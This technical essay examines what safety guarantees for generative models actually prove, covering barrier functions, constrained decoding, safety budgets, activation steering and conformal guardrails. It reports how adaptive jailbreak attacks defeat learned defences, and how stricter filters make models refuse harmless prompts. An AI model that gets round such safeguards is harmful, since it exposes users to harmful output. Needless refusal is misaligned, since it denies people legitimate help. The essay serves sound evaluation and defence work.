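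A proof can account for the approximation error. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) adds an explicit error term to the barrier condition, so that checking the condition at selected points establishes it everywhere between them. The resulting safe set is smaller and more conservative. For a generative model, it is simpler to compute h for every finished output and reject any output where h is negative. The assurance then comes from a check that anyone can repeat, and it doesn't depend on what happened during sampling.

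### What "safe" meant in each experiment

The same theorem covered four quite different specifications.

| Experiment | What counted as safe | What the rule still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz trajectories | A simulated 10-second path obeys three equations, with an average squared error of at most 0.001 | An error of 1 at one of the 1,000 steps, if the others are perfect |
| Bedroom with a fixed window | Pixels in a 50 × 70 patch match a reference picture, more loosely near the edge | Anything outside the patch |
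| Bedroom with a dark lower third | Pixels are close to black, with a weight that fades towards the top of the region | Any colour along the top edge of the region |
| Push-T robot task | The average squared bend in a plan is at most 1.5 | One sharp turn in an otherwise straight plan |

The Lorenz system is a set of equations known for the "butterfly effect", in which tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different paths. The unfiltered model drew convincing butterfly shapes that did not match the true path from the given start, while the filtered path followed the true one closely. The result is useful because a person looking at the unfiltered curve would have had no reason to doubt it. The rule compares each step with a simple numerical approximation of the equations, not with their exact solution.

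In the dark-bedroom experiment, the weight on the colour rule rose to 0.5 at the bottom of the picture. In another version, the target was light brown and the weight was at most 0.2, which permits larger departures from the target. Gadginmath and colleagues report 100% satisfaction for both, so the percentage alone does not show how strict a rule was.

The Push-T rule fits its stated purpose less well. Gadginmath and colleagues want smooth plans because abrupt movements can damage motors and gearboxes. Their formula adds up the squared bends in a plan of 16 waypoints and divides by 15, so a plan with one bend of squared size 22.5 would pass if the rest of it were straight. The formula also doesn't cover the join between one plan and the next. A separate cap on every bend, including those at the joins, would suit the purpose better.

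The filter reduced variety modestly. For each schedule, Gadginmath and colleagues generated 500 bedrooms with the fixed window and compared them with 500 unfiltered ones, ignoring the window itself. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set contains, fell about 10%, from 7.35 to between 6.62 and 6.66. They attribute the fall to the shared window, since fewer kinds of room suit it. They also conclude that the filter preserved image quality, because a standard measure of the difference from the unfiltered images stayed between 47.09 and 47.22 under all four schedules. That narrow range shows that the choice of schedule hardly mattered, but judging the filter itself would require the same measure between two sets of unfiltered images.

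The reported 100% satisfaction describes the outputs they sampled, and what it implies about the next output is a separate statistical question.

### When the sampler and the constraint use different spaces

All of these experiments constrained the numbers the model was refining, whether pixels, path coordinates or waypoints. Many image generators instead refine a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a decoder network then turns into pixels. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, the latent holds 16,384 numbers and the decoded image holds 786,432.

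Gadginmath and colleagues tried to place their reference window in a picture from this model. A distinct patch appeared in the right place, but it was blurred, discoloured and merged into the wall. They explain that the decoder is not invertible, so a certificate for the latent holds for the picture only up to the decoder's reconstruction error. They regard the certificate as exact only when the barrier and the sampler operate in the same space.

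The algebra suggests a slightly different diagnosis. Their barrier decodes the latent and scores the resulting pixels. If that score had ended at zero or above, the picture would have met the constraint by definition. The picture visibly violates the constraint, so the theorem's condition must have failed at some point. A tangent probably approximates a function poorly when that function contains an entire decoder. There may also be no latent that decodes to that exact window, in which case no filter could have succeeded. Checking the finished pixels would expose the failure under either explanation.

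The classifier trials failed instead because the barrier itself gave some unsafe pictures a high score. Checking the finished picture with the same classifier would not have exposed that failure.

### Projection and the quality of what remains

Projection methods for diffusion models correct the sample after each refinement step, as *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes. For a simple limit, such as a minimum distance from one point, a formula gives the nearest permitted point. Most curved constraints have no such formula, so the software has to search for the nearest permitted point with an approximate solver, as *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) notes. The guarantee then depends on the solver finding a point that meets the constraint.

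Projecting early is also a problem because many constraints make sense only for a finished object. For example, two atoms in a cloud of random positions have no chemical bond to judge as good or bad. According to *Integration Matters* (2026), repeatedly projecting such noisy states can distort the path to the finished output, and the usual methods also require someone to write the constraint as a formula beforehand.

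In *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints*, Christopher, Seamann and colleagues (2025) use a program that predicts the finished protein at each step, corrects that prediction towards the constraint instead of projecting the noisy state, and then adds noise back. Their theorem bounds the remaining distance between the corrected structure and the permitted set. With a penalty of finite strength, this distance can be small without being zero, so they measure success within tolerances, for example a bond length of 2.9 ± 0.2 ångströms.

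In the harder task, the program had to extend a protein so that it formed specified bonds with a smaller molecule. All of its designs met the constraints, but only 21.0% were usable, meaning that they also passed checks for a realistic structure. Three competing methods produced no usable designs in nearly 100,000 attempts. In an easier task, which required the protein to fit inside a box and around a cone, 97.8% of the new method's designs were usable. Constraint satisfaction was 100% in both tasks, so it could not be used to tell which task the program handled well.

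### Valid syntax with false content

In grammar-constrained decoding, the code matches the theorem much more closely. Masking tokens requires no tangent or solver, so the output has valid syntax if the parser is correct and runs to the end. The content can still be unsafe, as in the example of the lethal dose in valid JSON. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes constraint-guided generation as a component that "controls form but not content".

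*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how much enforcing an output format can reduce accuracy. Ray tested three small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Each answer had to follow a fixed JSON structure, called a schema. When Ray only requested the schema in the prompt, 61.5% of the outputs followed it and 19.7% of the answers were right. When software enforced the schema, 100% of the outputs followed it but only 11.0% of the answers were right. The share of outputs that followed the schema but gave a wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

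The share of outputs that were both right and usable fell only slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%, because the unconstrained models had put many right answers into broken JSON. The larger change was that failures shifted from broken JSON, which makes a program report an error, to well-formed wrong answers, which the program accepts.

In Ray's second experiment, one model received 200 requests to put a meeting in a calendar. It produced valid JSON every time, whether or not the schema was enforced, but the details were right in 91.5% of cases without enforcement and 48.0% with it. Nearly all the failures under enforcement were wrong durations. In one, a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute meeting. The schema allowed this error because it required only that the duration be a whole number of minutes, at least 1.

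Enforcing a constraint sometimes improves accuracy, as it did for one of Ray's three models. In a small follow-up, models gave 40.7% right answers when they solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards, against 26.8% when they had to answer directly in the schema. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models on 14 tasks and found that enforcement usually improved the content as well. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the accuracy score rose from 0.771 to as much as 0.986. Many of Chavan's tasks involved copying facts into the right fields. A typical mistake was writing a price as text instead of a number, which a grammar can prevent. Ray's puzzles required reasoning, and a strict format leaves a small model little room for it.

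Even Chavan's high scores need to be read carefully. One task was to search the web and then send an email. The smallest model never produced the email, but its output was still valid because the schema required only one action. Another model included both actions and received full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Larger models make fewer such mistakes, but they still follow a schema more reliably than they fill it in correctly. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, asked 21 models to extract facts from documents and transcripts into a schema that was given in the prompt but not enforced. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time but filled in only 79.8% of the values correctly. The best accuracy of any model was 83.0% on ordinary text and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted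 as wrong where the answer key said "American". The keys may also contain mistakes. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports substantial errors in the answer keys of every public benchmark it reviewed, though *The Structured Output Benchmark* is newer and may have fewer. The exact error rates are therefore uncertain, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

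Some of the missing content can be added to the specification. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) describes a syntactically perfect robot plan that places an object before grasping it, and adds a second layer of rules about the order of actions. *AGDecode* (2026) also adds rules about meaning, and notes that such methods are much more complex and time-consuming than syntactic ones. Adding rules works when someone can write them in advance. No general rule determines that Leo's meeting should last 30 minutes, since that depends on what the user asked for.

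### Four checks on a guarantee

- Find the variable that the formula constrains, and compare it with the thing that could cause harm. The arm's filter constrains planned waypoints, which are numbers in a computer. A person can be hurt only by the arm itself, or by what it is carrying.

- List the assumptions, and find out who checks each one while the system is running. For the arm, they include sensors that report where people are and a controller that follows the plan closely. The proof remains correct when a sensor fails, but it no longer applies to that kitchen.

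- Look for every place where the code departs from the theorem, such as a tangent, a solver that can stop early, a smooth substitute or a rounding rule. Ask for the lowest value of h among the finished outputs, as well as the share that passed. A filter that makes the smallest possible correction tends to leave outputs right at the limit. In the Lorenz experiment, h ended at almost exactly zero.

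- Ask what the system does when no output can meet the constraint. If a person steps to within 5 cm of the stationary arm, every possible plan breaks the 10 cm rule from its first waypoint, because that is where the arm already is. The tangent formula would normally still return a correction, and the program would still return a plan. Software services have a version of this problem. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) describes a run of 100 calls to a Claude model in which 55 ended up in a fallback mode, 45 because of limits on the rate of calls and 10 because the service rejected the request. A guarantee for the constrained mode does not cover such calls, so the system should at least record when it leaves that mode.

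### From a planned gap to a real one

Even if the arm passes the third check and every finished plan keeps 10 cm from each person's detected position, the real gap can be smaller. The arm may stray up to 3 cm from its planned path, a deviation called tracking error. The person can also move before the arm reacts. If the arm takes 0.2 seconds to respond to a sensor reading, someone walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 20 cm in that time. To keep a real clearance of 10 cm, the plan has to allow for both the tracking error and the person's movement.

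| Part of the planned gap | Distance |
|---|---|
| Real clearance wanted | 10 cm |
| Tracking error | 3 cm |
| Movement of the person, 1 m/s × 0.2 s | 20 cm |
| Planned clearance needed | 33 cm |

With the original rule, the person could walk into the arm in a tenth of a second, before the arm had begun to respond, even with the filter working perfectly. The theorem holds with either the original 10 or the replacement 33 in the barrier function, so the proof cannot show which number is right.

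The calculated clearance is reliable only if the inputs are right. Planning for a child running at 2 m/s would raise it to 53 cm. The delay also has to include the time the arm spends following an old plan. If the arm followed each plan for a full second before updating, a person walking at 1 m/s could cover another metre, and the arm would need 133 cm. The straight path between two waypoints can also pass closer to a person than either waypoint does. With waypoints 20 cm apart, this reduces the clearance by up to about 1.6 cm, so a careful supplier would plan for 34.5 cm.

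Delay is the largest item here. Cutting the arm's delay from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds would save 10 cm, while perfect tracking would save only 3 cm. When the surroundings change quickly, a wider margin is not enough to deal with delay. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) redesigned safety shields, which are programs that block dangerous actions, to account for observations that arrive late, and tested them in a driving simulator.

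A 33 cm gap also prevents the arm from putting a cup into someone's hand, because the hand is part of the person. The supplier could have the arm set the cup on a table instead, or write a separate rule for handovers with its own speed limit and calculation.

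## Checking a guarantee when the constraint is learned from examples

A supplier can correct a 10 cm rule to 34.5 cm because distance, speed and delay are all numbers. No similar calculation shows whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, because that depends on what the words mean, who reads them and what the reader does next. "Take two tablets every four hours" is sound advice for one medicine and dangerous for another. A list of banned words that included "overdose" would block a nurse's question about overdoses.

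Developers therefore learn the constraint from examples, usually by training a classifier on answers that people or another model have labelled. Some instead train a cost model, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. Both are mathematical functions of the text, so a constraint method can use either in place of a formula, and researchers can prove theorems about the result.

People may mislabel an answer, the examples may leave out a kind of harm, and the classifier may score an unfamiliar answer incorrectly. A proof that the constraint holds is only about the classifier's score, so it remains valid even when the score is wrong.

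### How a safety budget works

Ji and colleagues claim that their method, which gives each answer a safety cost budget, is safe "almost surely". Let d be the budget, c(t) the cost that a cost model gives token t, and z(t) the budget left before that token. The tracker starts at z(0) = d and follows the rule

z(t + 1) = (z(t) − c(t)) / γ

where γ is a discount factor equal to 1 or just below it. With γ = 1, this is plain subtraction, so a budget of 10 and costs of 3, 4 and 5 leave 7, then 3, then −2. With γ = 0.999, which they used in training part of the system, a cost at the 128th token counts for about 12% less than the same cost at the start.

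The program chooses each token based on z(t) and the text so far. While z(t) is above zero, it chooses tokens to minimise a task cost, which is lower for more helpful answers. Once z(t) falls to zero or below, the cost becomes infinite.

If a policy, meaning a rule for choosing tokens, had a nonzero chance of running out of budget, the infinite cost of those answers would make its average cost infinite. A policy with a finite average cost must therefore give such answers a probability of zero.

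The first condition is that some policy has a finite average cost, which requires the model to have some way to answer within the budget. A short refusal would usually be enough if the cost model assigns refusals a low cost. Somebody also has to find that policy, and the working program only approximates it.

The guarantee also requires an infinite penalty, but a program has to use a large finite one. With a penalty of 1,000, overspending once in 10,000 answers adds only 0.1 to a policy's average cost. That policy could still be the best one if overspending made the other answers slightly more helpful. Ji and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable cost approaches the infinite-penalty value as the penalty grows, but this doesn't show that any particular finite penalty rules out overspending.

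They also assume that no safety cost is negative, so the budget can never increase. Yet their average safety costs include −1.01 for one model and −2.94 for another. If the tracker uses such scores directly, harmless text adds to the budget, and a long harmless passage can offset a later harmful one. Counting negative scores as zero would prevent this. The tracker would stop at its limit either way, but only with this change would the limit cap the total of the positive scores.

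### "Almost surely" and "approaching one"

In their abstract, Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", but in their proof they use the usual meaning and conclude that the probability is 1.

The distinction between "almost surely" and "always" matters for continuous quantities. A dart thrown at random has zero probability of landing on one exact point, although it could land there. But a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length has only finitely many possible answers, so staying within budget with probability one means never producing an over-budget answer.

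A probability "approaching one" is a weaker guarantee than a probability of one. It describes a series of probabilities, such as 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, none of which has to reach one. It tells the reader little without knowing which quantity has to increase along the series, perhaps the penalty or the number of candidates, and how large that quantity was in the system being offered.

### Why one model scored 91.04% and the other 100%

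Ji and colleagues tested their program on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset with 37,400 training examples and 3,400 test examples. They counted an answer as safe if its total cost was at most 10, as measured by the same cost model that guided the search.

| Model | Safety rate without the method | With the budget search | With the search and a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 29.47% | 88.14% | 91.04% |
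| Beaver-7B-v3 | 75.89% | 99.7% | 100% |

The critic is a network with about 0.7 billion parameters that predicts, partway through an answer, whether the budget will last.

The search can return an over-budget answer because it has no final step that withholds one. In one setting, the program generates 128 possible continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and repeats. If every candidate breaks the budget, it generates a second batch, avoiding the tokens that failed. If that batch fails too, it continues with the candidates it has and eventually returns the best of them. On 3,400 prompts, Alpaca's failure rate of 8.96% would mean about 305 over-budget answers.

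Beaver's earlier safety training also gave the search more acceptable candidates than it had with Alpaca, which seems to have offered almost none for some prompts. Ji and colleagues also tried a simpler method that generates 500 complete answers and picks the best one within budget. If each answer had a 29.47% chance of staying within budget whatever the prompt, at least one of the 500 would virtually always do so. The method's safety rate was only 65.74%, which suggests that for about a third of the prompts, none of the 500 answers qualified. Such prompts come close to violating the theorem's first condition.

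Alpaca's score would have risen to 100% if the program had replaced every over-budget answer with a fixed refusal that the cost model gave a low cost. That might be a sensible feature, but it would not make the cost model better at recognising harm. Similarly, Beaver's 100% shows that the search satisfied the cost model on every test prompt, not that people would find every answer harmless.

Another comparison by Ji and colleagues shows that a method can score well on safety while giving poor answers. A method that chose each token largely by its safety cost reached a safety rate of 98.4% with Beaver, but its average helpfulness score fell from 5.83 to 0.01, and the sample answers trail off in ungrammatical fragments. Their own method scored 10.27 on helpfulness, though that score also came from a learned model. It was slow, taking 71 seconds per answer with Alpaca instead of 1.1. They leave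 to future work whether the guarantee holds against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

### A learned boundary inside the model

Tran and colleagues apply a learned constraint to a model's activations instead of its text. They split HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours that researchers use to test chatbots, into 320 for training and 80 for testing. An automatic classifier from the same project labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

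Every token inherits its answer's label, so this produced about 2.75 million labelled examples per model. They provide much less evidence than the same number of independent examples would, because they come from only 320 behaviours, and if the classifier mislabels a 500-token answer, it adds 500 wrong examples.

For each language model, the researchers trained four small networks to act as barrier functions. Training pushes all four values above zero for safe examples and at least one below zero for unsafe examples, but it does not guarantee that every example ends up on the correct side. The software then combines the four values into one barrier value, b, which approximates the smallest of them but is always slightly lower. The approximation therefore errs only on the side of caution, unlike the smooth substitute in the two-window image experiment.

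During generation, the software computes b at each token. If b is zero or positive, it changes nothing. If b is negative, it looks at how the activations moved since the previous token and makes the smallest change to that movement that satisfies

rise in b along the movement ≥ −α × b

where α sets the strength of the correction. In the main experiments, α was 0.01. Suppose that b was 0.5 at the previous token and is −2 at the new one. The rule requires a rise of at least 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 from the previous position instead of a fall of 2.5. If b were a linear function, the corrected value would be 0.52, which is back inside the boundary. If b had already been −2 at the previous token, the corrected value would be −1.98, which is still outside. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a single correction may not reach the safe set.

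Their theorem shows that, in this local movement, activations inside the learned boundary stay inside and those outside move towards it, as long as the barrier is smooth and the linear approximation is good enough over one step. It does not show that the resulting text is harmless. The software corrects activations at the model's 20th layer, and the later layers and the choice of token can still turn activations with a positive b into harmful text. Tran and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on the quality of the learned barriers because finite training data cannot provide what a worst-case guarantee would require, which is a barrier that matches the safety of the text for every prompt and answer.

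### What the tests of the boundary found

Tran and colleagues measured how often fixed and adaptive attacks drew a harmful answer from four models. They prepared the fixed attacks in advance, using the same nine methods that had supplied the training examples. The adaptive attacks, which they kept out of training, searched for prompts that worked against the model with its defence switched on.

| Model | Fixed attacks, undefended | Fixed attacks, defended | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, defended |
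|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% | 0.00% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% | 0.83% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06% | 1.28% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% | 0.66% | 62% | 24.8% |

The defence helped in every case, but Gemma, the model with the best result against fixed attacks (0.00%), had the worst result against the adaptive one (53%). The 53% is an average with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between training runs, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even so, a supplier who reported only the 0.00% would badly mislead buyers about how the system would cope with a determined attacker.

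A stronger correction can reduce the success of adaptive attacks, but it can also make the model less useful for ordinary tasks. When Tran and colleagues raised α from 0.01 to 1 for Qwen, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 24.8% to 2.67%. However, the model's refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts rose from 29.44% to 76.93%, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 55.65% to 37.80%.

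The paper describes the weaker setting as preserving the models' abilities, which is true except for Qwen's score on a set of school mathematics problems, which fell from 24.94% to 12.95%. Three competing steering methods produced nearly the same fall, so the cause may be something in the set-up they share with the barrier method, not the barrier.

The HarmBench classifier that labelled the training answers also scored the test answers. The test on 80 held-out behaviours shows whether the barrier works on new requests, but not whether the classifier consistently misses some kind of harm. If it does, answers with that harm are used as safe examples in training and counted as safe in the test.

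When people notice a missing kind of harm, they can train a barrier for it and add it to the others. Tran and colleagues trained separate barriers for 14 categories of harm on Qwen. A single barrier cut the rate of harmful answers across all categories from 22.77% to 4.74% on average, and all 14 together cut it to 0.86%. The same classifier judged these answers, so the measured improvement covers only harms it can recognise.

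### A statistical bound on the score

Conformal methods use past cases to draw a conclusion about a new one, and they require no knowledge of how the model works. Suppose a supplier has scored 99 answers for harm and is about to generate another from the same source. If all 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score has at most a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding the other 99. The highest past score is therefore an upper limit for the new one with at least 99% probability. Conformal risk control extends this approach to the average of a loss, such as a harm score.

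Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use it to certify the output of language models. They rely on a guardrail, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is safe. For a prompt x and an answer y, they define the risk as

R(x, y) = 1 − G(safe | x, y)

where G is the guardrail's probability. An answer that the guardrail rates 90% likely to be safe has a risk of 0.1. They run the system on a calibration set of prompts, average the risks and add a margin that depends on the number of prompts. With 500 prompts, an average risk of 0.05 and 95% confidence, their formulas give an upper limit of about 0.075.

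Kang and colleagues state their theorem as though the limit applied to the risk of each answer, but their proof concerns the expected risk, and their experiments compare the limit with an average. Like any limit on an average, it can be met even when the risk varies widely between answers. An average of 0.05 over 1,000 answers could come from 50 answers to which the guardrail assigns a probability of 1 of being unsafe and 950 to which it assigns a probability of 0.

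The average also reflects the guardrail's scores rather than the number of harmful answers. Suppose the guardrail gives each of 1,000 answers a risk of 0.02, but 100 of them are harmful in a way it does not detect. The average risk is 0.02, although 10% of the answers are harmful. More calibration prompts would narrow the margin around 0.02 but would not bring the figure closer to 10%.

The system that Kang and colleagues certify checks an answer as the model writes it. It divides the text into claims, which usually end at a full stop or a new line. When the guardrail flags a claim, the software deletes it and generates a replacement. They prove that a basic version of this procedure gives the same mix of answers as generating complete answers and discarding those the guardrail rejects. The proof assumes that the guardrail rejects any answer whose opening it rejects. An answer that quotes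 a racist claim and then refutes it could break this assumption, because the guardrail might reject the quotation but accept the whole answer. The software would then delete the quotation before the model reached the refutation.

They tested the system on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two public sets of harmful requests, and added text designed to defeat the underlying model. In every configuration they certified for an average risk of at most 0.10, the measured average stayed below that level. This is good evidence that the statistics work when the test prompts resemble the calibration prompts. The same guardrail supplied the risk scores and checked the claims, so the experiment gives little evidence of whether the scores match human judgement.

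### Why exchangeability matters

Calibration relies on past prompts being representative of future ones. If a supplier calibrates a chatbot on questions from January and a new drug becomes popular in June, the later questions are no longer exchangeable with the earlier ones, so the January calculation doesn't cover them, even though it was correct. The inequalities that Kang and colleagues use usually make the slightly stronger assumption that the calibration prompts are independent draws from one fixed population.

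Attackers break the assumption deliberately. They discard the prompts that fail, keep the ones that succeed and share them, so the prompts that reach the system depend on its weaknesses. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, a limit calibrated on fixed attacks against the defended Gemma would have been close to zero, while the adaptive attack succeeded about half the time. The added text in Kang and colleagues' tests targeted the underlying model without its guardrail, so their results do not cover an attacker who adapts to the complete system.

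The choice of calibration set also affects what the limit means when nobody is attacking. A set containing only harmful requests gives an average for harmful requests. Ordinary users mostly ask about other things, so their average may be much lower, but it may also include harms that the test sets leave out, such as bad medical advice in reply to an innocent question. A supplier who quotes a conformal limit should therefore state the source and date of the calibration prompts, and recalculate the limit when the model, the guardrail or the users change.

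### The harm that a shared judge cannot find

In an invented example, a chatbot generates 10 million responses, of which 1 in 1,000 would be harmful. A learned constraint blocks every response that its classifier labels unsafe. The classifier misses 3% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Responses | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 9,700 | 300 |
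| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 109,600 | 9,890,400 |

The constraint reduces harmful responses from 10,000 to 300. But suppose the supplier tests the system by running the same classifier over the delivered responses. All 9,890,400 pass, because the system has already blocked everything the classifier would flag. The constraint satisfaction rate would be 100% whether the classifier missed 3% of the harmful responses or 90%.

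The test also doesn't count the 99,900 harmless responses that the system blocked, which make up 91% of everything it blocked. Most of these refusals would be a nuisance, but some could be harmful, for instance if the user wanted first-aid advice after an accidental overdose.

Making the classifier stricter reduces the number of harmful responses it misses but increases the number of harmless ones it blocks. Suppose that a stricter setting misses only 1% of harmful responses but flags 5% of harmless ones. Harmful responses delivered fall from 300 to 100, while harmless ones blocked rise from 99,900 to 499,500. For each additional harmful response it stops, the stricter setting blocks about 2,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile for instructions on making a weapon but excessive for rude jokes, so the supplier needs to know what the 300 responses contain as well as how many there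 are.

### Checking the judge against people

The main safety results from Ji and colleagues, Tran and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues all come from automatic judges, which are models that score other models' outputs. Checking how reliable these scores are requires comparing them with human labels on the same answers.

Overall agreement is a poor measure for this purpose. In the invented example, a judge that labeled every answer safe would agree with perfect labels 99.9% of the time, while the classifier, which catches 97% of the harm, would agree only 99.0%. A useful comparison therefore reports the share of harmful answers that the judge misses separately from the share of harmless answers that it flags.

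Finding the misses by checking delivered responses at random takes a lot of reading, because only about one in 33,000 is harmful. A reviewer who read 1,000 would have roughly a 3% chance of seeing one. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly marked 1% of harmless responses as harmful, reading 33,000 would produce about 330 false alarms for one real case. A second reviewer could reread the flagged responses and dismiss most of the false alarms, but an ambiguous answer is likely to mislead both reviewers.

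It takes the supplier much less work to start with answers that people already know to be harmful. The classifier should miss about 30 out of 1,000 such answers, which is enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate. The answers must come from somewhere other than the classifier's own flags, such as users' complaints or human testers. Otherwise the sample contains only harms that the classifier can detect, and the miss rate will look close to zero. The sample should also resemble the harm that occurs in use, because a classifier that recognises nearly all insults may miss most dangerous medical advice.

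A second automatic judge can help if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first but its errors were unrelated, it would flag 291 of the 300 harmful responses, along with about 98,900 harmless ones, so people would still have to sort through the results. If both judges were trained on the same labels, they may miss many of the same harmful responses, and the second would then flag far fewer of the 300.

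People also disagree about what counts as harmful, and averaging their labels can hide how many of the missed responses everyone considers harmful. Suppose all the reviewers agree about 6,000 of the 10,000 harmful responses, and only a majority considers the other 4,000 harmful. One system might miss 30 of the agreed cases and 270 of the disputed ones, while another misses 300 agreed cases. Both miss 3% overall, but the second lets through ten times as many of the responses that all the reviewers consider harmful. A supplier can show this difference by publishing the miss rate for each group, along with the instructions the reviewers followed.

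## Working out what a test without failures shows

A classifier that catches all 1,000 harmful answers in a test may still miss some of the next 1,000. If its true miss rate were one in 2,000, there would be no misses in about 60% of tests this size. The same problem arises when 500 bedroom pictures all match the reference window, or when a robot arm touches nobody in 3,000 approaches. A test without failures puts a plausible upper limit on the failure rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

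### The upper limit after no failures

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier a clean test would have to be. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, and take as the upper limit the value of p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Rearranging gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this shortcut to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, if the sample had more than 30 patients.

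| Trials, all clean | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 7,300 approaches at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 215 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 44 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.007 |

At 20 approaches a day, one arm would need about 410 years to support a claim of one in a million. A thousand arms could finish in 150 days, but this would require exposing people to a product that nobody had yet shown to be safe.

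The 3,000 clean runs do not rule out seven contacts a year, but people often mistake that limit for an estimate. The 95% means that if the rate were 0.1% or higher, at least 95% of such tests would include a contact. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.1%. To give a probability for the rate itself, the supplier needs a prior, which describes how likely each rate seemed before the test. The uniform and Jeffreys priors, two standard choices that statisticians intend to be neutral, give averages of 2.4 and 1.2 contacts a year after the same clean test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends putting all the available information into the prior.

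### When some trials fail

If the arm touches someone twice in 3,000 runs, the observed rate is 0.067%. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with that result. At its upper end, U, there is a 2.5% chance of two or fewer contacts. At its lower end, L, there is a 2.5% chance of two or more. For x failures in n trials, U satisfies

Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) × U^k × (1 − U)^(n − k) = 0.025

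where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail. The equation for L is the same, except that the sum runs from x to n.

| Contacts in 3,000 runs | 95% interval for the rate | Contacts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.12% | 0 to 9 |
| 1 | 0.0008% to 0.19% | 0.06 to 14 |
| 2 | 0.008% to 0.24% | 0.6 to 18 |
| 5 | 0.05% to 0.39% | 4 to 28 |

The first row gives 0.12% instead of 0.10% because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures, the interval's upper limit is about 3.7/n. A supplier can use either convention but should say which.

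### The cost of testing for rare harm

The classic statement of the problem is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

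That is the most favourable case. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering the distance without a death. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer fleet would be harder to assess because it would have to drive further to produce as many deaths. If the fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 5 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of demonstrating the improvement.

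Testing for more common harms requires much less driving. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports statistically significant reductions in injury crashes and airbag deployments over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so an equally safe fleet would have a 30% chance of having none. Across five cities, according to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars had covered over 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer serious or fatal injury crashes than human drivers on the same routes. That is strong evidence about serious and fatal injury crashes combined, but the distance is below the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths alone.

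### What breaks the calculation

The formula applies only to independent trials. Suppose the supplier's 3,000 runs consist of 30 kitchen layouts with 100 repeats of each. If the layout alone determines whether the arm touches someone, the repeats add no information, so the real sample size is 30 and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. The same problem arises with language models when the software always selects the most probable token, because repeating a prompt produces the same answer. Random sampling makes the repeats informative, but only about that prompt.

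A test that collects one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using the most probable tokens, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% produced at least one harmful answer.

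Test conditions also have to match those in use. Martyn Thomas wrote of the driving calculation that test miles count only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" (Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*). If only 100 of the arm's 3,000 clean runs involved a child, the upper limit on the contact rate for children is 3%. In a home with 1,000 approaches involving children a year, that would allow 30 contacts with children, although the overall limit suggests no more than seven contacts with anyone.

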